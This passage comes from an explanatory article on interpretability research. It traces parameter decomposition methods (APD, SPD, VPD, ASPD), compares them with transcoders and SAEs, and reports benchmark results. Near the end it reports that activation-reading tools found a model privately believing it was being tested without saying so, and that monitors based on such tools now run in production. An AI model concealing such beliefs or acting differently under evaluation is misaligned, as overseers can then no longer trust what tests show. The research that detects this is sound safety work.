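The attributions were another weakness. Filan compared the problem to a car's brakes. If you aren't braking, removing the brakes makes no difference, but pressing the pedal slightly does. Gradients measure the effect of slight changes, so they can be wrong about the effect of removal. They can also miss a part that matters. When an attention layer focuses almost entirely on one token, small changes to its weights barely affect the output, even though removing those weights would change it a lot.

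### What SPD changed

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced most of this procedure. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads along one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes along another, $\mathbf{u}_c$. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, storing a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. If a mechanism needs several subcomponents, they have to be grouped afterwards.

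SPD also drops $k$ and the gradient attributions. A tiny network attached to each subcomponent learns to predict its causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number from 0 to 1. An importance of 1 means that SPD must leave the subcomponent alone on this input, and 0 means that it can remove any amount of it. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1:

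$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

The network must still produce its original output. A penalty on $\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$ pushes the importances towards zero, so a subcomponent keeps a high importance only if removing it would change the output. The full loss also includes the faithfulness term from APD and a version of the random test that alters one layer at a time, which is less noisy.

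### Why any combination must be removable

It isn't enough to remove all the unneeded parts at once and check that the output stays the same. Suppose we split a weight of 2 into 2, 5 and −5. Removing both the 5 and the −5 changes nothing, so they look unneeded, but removing only one of them would make the output wrong.

Braun and colleagues describe a worse case. A separate network is trained for each task the original can do, and these networks become the components. One more component equals the original weights minus all the others. The components then sum exactly to the original weights, and one is enough for any task, but the separately trained networks may work nothing like the original.

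SPD's random test catches this. On an input for the first task, it might run the first specialist with 30% of the second and 80% of the leftover component, and the result would almost certainly be wrong. If parts are idle, removing any combination of them, in any amounts, shouldn't change the output. There are infinitely many combinations, so training can only sample them.

### SPD's results against APD

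On the superposition networks, SPD matched the directions and removed nearly all of the shrinkage. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried versions with an extra matrix in the middle that passes its input through unchanged.

| Network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
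| 5 features, extra matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, extra matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The extra matrix tests for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. A transcoder could describe the pass-through step with more and more specialised features. SPD's subcomponents have to add up to the matrix, so extra ones don't help. In the two-dimensional case, SPD used two of the 20 subcomponents available, the minimum for a matrix of rank two.

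SPD also handled a three-layer network that computed 102 functions with 51 neurons, whereas APD had struggled with networks deeper than two layers. But the results for the two- and three-layer networks still depended on the random starting point.

### When the known answer is in doubt

APD and SPD disagreed about the output matrix of the 50-neuron network. Both split the input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, but SPD treated it as a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't been sure beforehand which answer was right. They concluded that SPD's was, and attributed APD's to a bad choice of $k$. SPD also split the block when they set its importance penalty too high, but a large reconstruction error then revealed the mistake.

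The network itself turned out to be a poor test. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's good performance to an unintended feature of its design, which mixed a little of each input into the outputs for the others. The neurons lowered the loss by using this mixing, and their advantage disappeared without it. A variant without the mixing does seem to compute in superposition if its training penalizes large errors more heavily, so a better test is now available.

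Toy networks can expose a bad method, and APD's failures on them led directly to SPD. The successes show that weights can contain enough information to separate overlapping mechanisms, but they are much weaker evidence for the January claim that SAEs find the wrong pieces. In the five-feature network, for example, the directions that best describe the activations are also the ones the network uses, so a good SAE should find them too. The pass-through matrix is a closer test of the claim, but Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated only that SPD avoids splitting there. They argued that a transcoder would fail, but didn't demonstrate it.

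The toy networks also satisfy the assumption that mechanisms add up in parameter space, but real networks may not. Sharkey told Filan he hadn't decided whether a natural network has one true decomposition or only a shortest explanation that people prefer.

### Small transformers

Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025). The original importance predictor processes each token separately, so it can't assign more importance to the second "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" than to the first. They added a small attention layer to give it context.

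They first decomposed a two-layer transformer trained to find a special token earlier in a sequence and predict the token that followed it. The first layer marks the token after the special one, and the second layer finds the marked token and copies it to the end. SPD recovered this circuit with one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of any of 128 possible tokens.

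The decomposed model's outputs were nearly identical to the original's, but its attention pattern in the first layer was noticeably different. The difference may be harmless, because most positions in that layer don't affect the answer, but it shows that a decomposed model can reproduce the original's outputs without reproducing its internal steps.

They then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Across both, 96 subcomponents were active. In the first MLP layer, two responded only to parts of Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original model made his correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the other athlete's. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit had removed only the link from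 the athlete to the sport.

Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where GPT-2 stores these facts, but two sentences are little evidence. A decomposition trained on so few examples leaves most of the network's weights unused, and SPD can combine those weights into circuits that the original network never had. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only a random subset of the layers at a time during training, but GPT-2 has no known correct decomposition to check the result against.

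## Parameter decomposition on language models in 2026

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made up for the lack of a known answer by applying a stricter test of mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which a decomposition reflects how a network computes its output. Goodfire published their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use), in May 2026.

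### What the adversary searches for

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and learned causal importances. SPD checked those importances by running the network with the supposedly idle subcomponents set to random strengths, but random sampling almost never finds the most damaging combination.

Suppose 10,000 subcomponents have an importance of zero on some input, but each would shift the score of the next word by 1 at full strength, half of them upwards and half downwards. If each subcomponent is set to a random strength between 0 and 1, the shifts mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 29. Switching on only the subcomponents that raise the score would shift it by 5,000.

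VPD looks for such combinations deliberately:

$$\max_{m}\; D\big(f(x\,|\,W),\; f(x\,|\,W'(m))\big) \quad \text{with } g_c(x) \le m_c \le 1$$

Here $m_c$ is the strength of subcomponent $c$, $g_c(x)$ is its causal importance, $W'(m)$ is the set of weights rebuilt at those strengths, and $D$ is the KL divergence between the two outputs. The search takes a few steps of gradient ascent, and training then adjusts the subcomponents and importances to reduce the divergence it found. The adversary can't change the strength of a subcomponent with an importance of 1, so raising importances protects the output, but the training loss penalizes this.

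The method treats any part of a matrix that the subcomponents don't cover as an extra piece with an importance of zero. The adversary can switch this piece on and off too, so a decomposition can't leave real computation out of the subcomponents.

VPD also adds a penalty on how often each subcomponent is needed. Two unrelated mechanisms that work on different inputs can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, and SPD's penalty didn't favor separating them. That penalty is 1,000 whether one subcomponent is fully important on 1,000 tokens or two are fully important on 500 tokens each. The new term multiplies each subcomponent's total importance by roughly the logarithm of that total. This gives $1{,}000 \times \log_2 1{,}001 \approx 9{,}967$ for the merged subcomponent and $2 \times 500 \times \log_2 501 \approx 8{,}969$ for the pair, so the new penalty favors splitting them.

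### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed all of its matrices except those that convert between tokens and vectors. The 24 decomposed matrices contain about 28 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 stayed in use, and an average token needed about 205 of them.

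They then measured how well the rebuilt model predicted text with different subcomponents switched on:

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

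The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss. The loss of 2.72 mostly confirms that the pieces add up to roughly the original weights. With 205 subcomponents per token, the loss is 2.94, about what the original model had 12% of the way through training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though the two models may be too different for the comparison to mean much.

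VPD also worked on attention layers, which had been difficult for SAEs and transcoders. An attention layer has several heads that each draw information from tokens separately, and one computation can be spread across many heads. In the model's second attention layer, VPD found a pair of subcomponents that together make several heads attend to the tokens just before the current one. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other subcomponents of the same matrix changed it little.

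The two subcomponents in this pair are important on 97% and almost 100% of tokens. When a reader suggested that VPD relies on each component mattering for only a few tokens, one of the developers cited the pair as a counterexample, but conceded that VPD would struggle if a layer contained many circuits that were all used on every token. It would struggle because it separates two mechanisms by finding inputs that need one and not the other, and no such inputs exist when both are used on every token.

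### Comparison with transcoders

VPD's developers compared the method with transcoders, a comparison missing from the work on SPD. They trained ordinary per-layer transcoders on the same model, as well as cross-layer ones, which write to several later layers.

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD gave a lower loss than either kind of transcoder for the same number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting the parts, including one that counted active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train to match each layer's activations. When the methods were given matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead. VPD still held up better when each method was judged by an objective it hadn't trained on.

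The researchers measured readability with intruder detection, in which a language model is given several texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing gets 20% right. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders, and better than transcoders trained on the final output, but only after the researchers filtered out importances below 0.1. This filter seems reasonable, because dropping subcomponents below that threshold barely changed the rebuilt model's loss.

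VPD and the transcoders differed most clearly in feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. The transcoders used almost all their dictionary entries, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000, and a geometric check confirmed that they were splitting features rather than finding new ones.

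This result supports the January argument better than the toy networks did. The researcher chooses the size of a transcoder's dictionary, and the model's computation doesn't depend on that choice. So if a larger dictionary produces more pieces, they can't all be part of the model's computation. The number of VPD's pieces stays constant, which is what one would expect if they were the right ones, though it doesn't prove that they are.

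### Six subcomponents or 150

Given "The princess lost", the small model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents responsible, first without the adversary. They needed only six, which form two pathways:

- Four of them carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", starting in the first MLP layer and passing through the last attention layer.
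- The other two respond to the verb "lost" in the third MLP layer and make a pronoun more likely.

These six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". It's a neat explanation, and random ablation supports it. Adversarial ablation doesn't:

| Probability of "her" | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| All others off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Others at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Others chosen by the adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

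The column for 150 subcomponents comes from a second search, which included the adversary. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", and they do better than the full model because there are no competing predictions when everything else is off. But they leave out the parts that suppress those predictions in the full model. The larger set isn't complete either, since the adversary can still lower its probability for "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to explain all 150.

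They repeated the exercise with "The prince lost his crown" and got 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess set. The subcomponents that carry gender from "prince" were less specific than those for "princess". When the researchers ran the princess sentence with the six main subcomponents for "prince", the model predicted "his". The model seems to predict male pronouns by default unless something contradicts them.

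A third example gives better evidence that the adversary detects something real. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing one group of attention subcomponents from the original model cuts this to 0.015. If only the subcomponents found for this prompt are left on, removing the same group leaves the probability near 1, so this simpler test would wrongly suggest that the group doesn't matter. With the adversary, the probability falls to 0.021. Bushnaq and colleagues believe much of the earlier research on circuits has the same weakness as the simpler test, because researchers looked for a small set of parts that reproduces an output and didn't test the rest adversarially.

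### Longer searches and a hand-made edit

VPD's decomposition fails when the adversary searches for longer. The divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore completely change the model's predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they suggest requiring it only for ablations that people would realistically perform. They don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible attack, because unused circuits always produce a little interference, and a determined adversary can make it add up, as with the 10,000 small shifts above. Their standard is sensible for someone with a particular edit in mind, but it gives no general rule for when a decomposition is faithful enough.

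They also edited the model by hand. They picked a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its write direction so that the model would predict "o", which makes a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, they trained small adapters (extra low-rank weights added to the same matrix) to do the same thing. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit both near emoticons and in other text. One trained on only 10 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but larger ones elsewhere. They chose this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so most other edits would probably be harder.

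The diagrams of how subcomponents influence each other are also limited, because each influence is estimated with gradients and reduced to a single number for one prompt. Nobody could compute the model's output from such a diagram without running the model. It shows where information flows but not what function each step computes, so it falls short of the complete causal account that parameter decomposition is supposed to make possible.

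### A challenge from the University of Florida

When VPD's developers announced it, they thought parameter decomposition was more or less ready for models that people care about. In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai reported in *Weights Read and Write Features* that VPD failed on larger models, and they proposed a different method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

They argue that a weight matrix can be divided in many ways and that activations show which divisions the model really uses. ASPD learns a dictionary of activation features, much as an SAE does, and ties each feature to one rank-one piece of a weight matrix. The piece is on exactly when its feature is active. For a matrix $W$ with input $x$, the rebuilt output is

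$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \mathbb{1}[f_c > 0]\,(\mathbf{v}_c \cdot x)\,\mathbf{u}_c$$

where $f_c$ is the strength of the feature and $\mathbb{1}[f_c > 0]$ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise. Training makes $\hat{y}$ match $Wx$, and makes the features rebuild the activations they came from. VPD has to judge each piece by its effect on the model's final output, many layers later. ASPD gets its training signal at the matrix itself, which Cao and colleagues think is why it copes better with deep models.

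They compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models, using the intruder test and an editing test. For the editing test, they trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output and chose one of its features as the target. They then removed the weight components that most affected the target and measured its share of the total change in SAE features. The table shows this share divided by the share obtained when the same number of components were removed at random.

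| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder score: ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Intruder score: transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder score: VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Edit, relative to random: ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Edit, relative to random: transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Edit, relative to random: VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD's components in Gemma were no more readable than chance on the intruder test, where a random guess scores 0.20. The tokens that activated them also overlapped heavily. In Qwen, VPD scored barely above chance, and its edits were no better targeted than random ones. When Cao and colleagues edited several features at once in Qwen, ASPD reached 11.1 times the random result, while VPD reached 0.8 times.

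The ratios make these edits look more precise than they are. In the single-feature test on Qwen, only 5.3% of the change fell on the target with ASPD, compared with 5.0% with the transcoder and 2.0% with VPD. ASPD's large advantage over the transcoder in the table comes mainly from a weaker random baseline.

VPD's failure also calls for some caution. Each model contributed only one matrix, and each was of a different kind: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2, an MLP output matrix in Gemma and an attention output matrix in Qwen. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from model size. Cao and colleagues also trained VPD themselves and used the same loss weights on all three models, although VPD has many settings that need tuning. Filtering out low importances raised VPD's score to 0.53 on GPT-2 but only to 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. Better tuning might help, but so far the evidence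 that VPD works comes from a four-layer model.

The tests also favour methods that find readable activation features. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a feature can be easy to describe without the network using it. The editing test counts an edit as precise if it changes a single SAE feature. If SAE features are the wrong pieces, as Chughtai and Bushnaq suspect, changing only one of them doesn't show that an edit is precise. ASPD has a similar problem, because neither of its training goals depends on what the later layers do. It could learn "red square" as one feature even if those layers use colour and shape separately.

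Cao and colleagues' strongest evidence that ASPD finds real mechanisms comes from testing it on a known circuit. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and earlier researchers had traced which attention heads are responsible. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of the model and found components that match several of the known steps. One head steers the model away from the repeated name, and removing two components from its weights largely suppressed its attention to that name. Some other components were less specific than the known circuit. For example, one responded to a token after any name, while the corresponding step in the circuit depends on the token after "John".

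### Is a transcoder a parameter decomposition?

Cao and colleagues also argue that the two camps are closer than they look. Leaving out constant offsets, one feature of a transcoder contributes

$$\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{v}_c \cdot x)\,\mathbf{u}_c = \mathbb{1}[\mathbf{v}_c \cdot x > 0]\;\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top x$$

The right-hand side is a rank-one matrix applied to $x$, with a switch that turns it on or off. A transcoder trained to imitate a single weight matrix therefore splits it into rank-one pieces, each with a rule for when it's needed. ASPD generalises this by allowing the switch to depend on something other than the read direction $\mathbf{v}_c$.

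The algebra is right, but a transcoder only has to give the right output with its idle pieces off. SPD and VPD also require that the pieces add up to the original weights and that any combination of idle pieces can be removed. A transcoder doesn't have to meet these requirements, so it can keep splitting features as its dictionary grows.

Cao and colleagues added the missing requirements to their transcoder. On Qwen, its intruder score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when the pieces had to add up to the weights, and to 0.22 when the model's output had to survive random ablation of the idle pieces. They left both requirements out of ASPD, though they still think the second is valuable because it prevents feature splitting. So far, the methods that produce readable pieces in large models lack the best safeguards against invented ones.

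### Useful tools without a full explanation

Some researchers doubt that decomposing either activations or weights is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are, and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it's right, a learned dictionary of either activations or weights solves a much smaller problem than people thought.

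Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from full explanation for more practical reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had spent years trying to break models into interpretable parts and describe how they interact. It now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and usable tools are needed more urgently. Newer models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems. The team also has to investigate cases in which models have misbehaved.

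The tools that are working well translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. They used this on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

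Like an SAE, this method learns by reconstructing activations, and its training objective doesn't depend on what later layers do with them. Its success shows that work on activations can be useful, contrary to a literal reading of the January title. But Chughtai and Bushnaq doubted whether such work would find the variables a model computes with, and a description can be helpful without showing that it has found them. The training doesn't directly reward faithfulness to the model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

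The change of priorities also doesn't show that parameter decomposition is the better route, because a full account of a network built from its weights may be just as hard to finish. Chughtai was among the Google DeepMind researchers who announced a similar change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which he wrote with Smith, Neel Nanda and others, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly.
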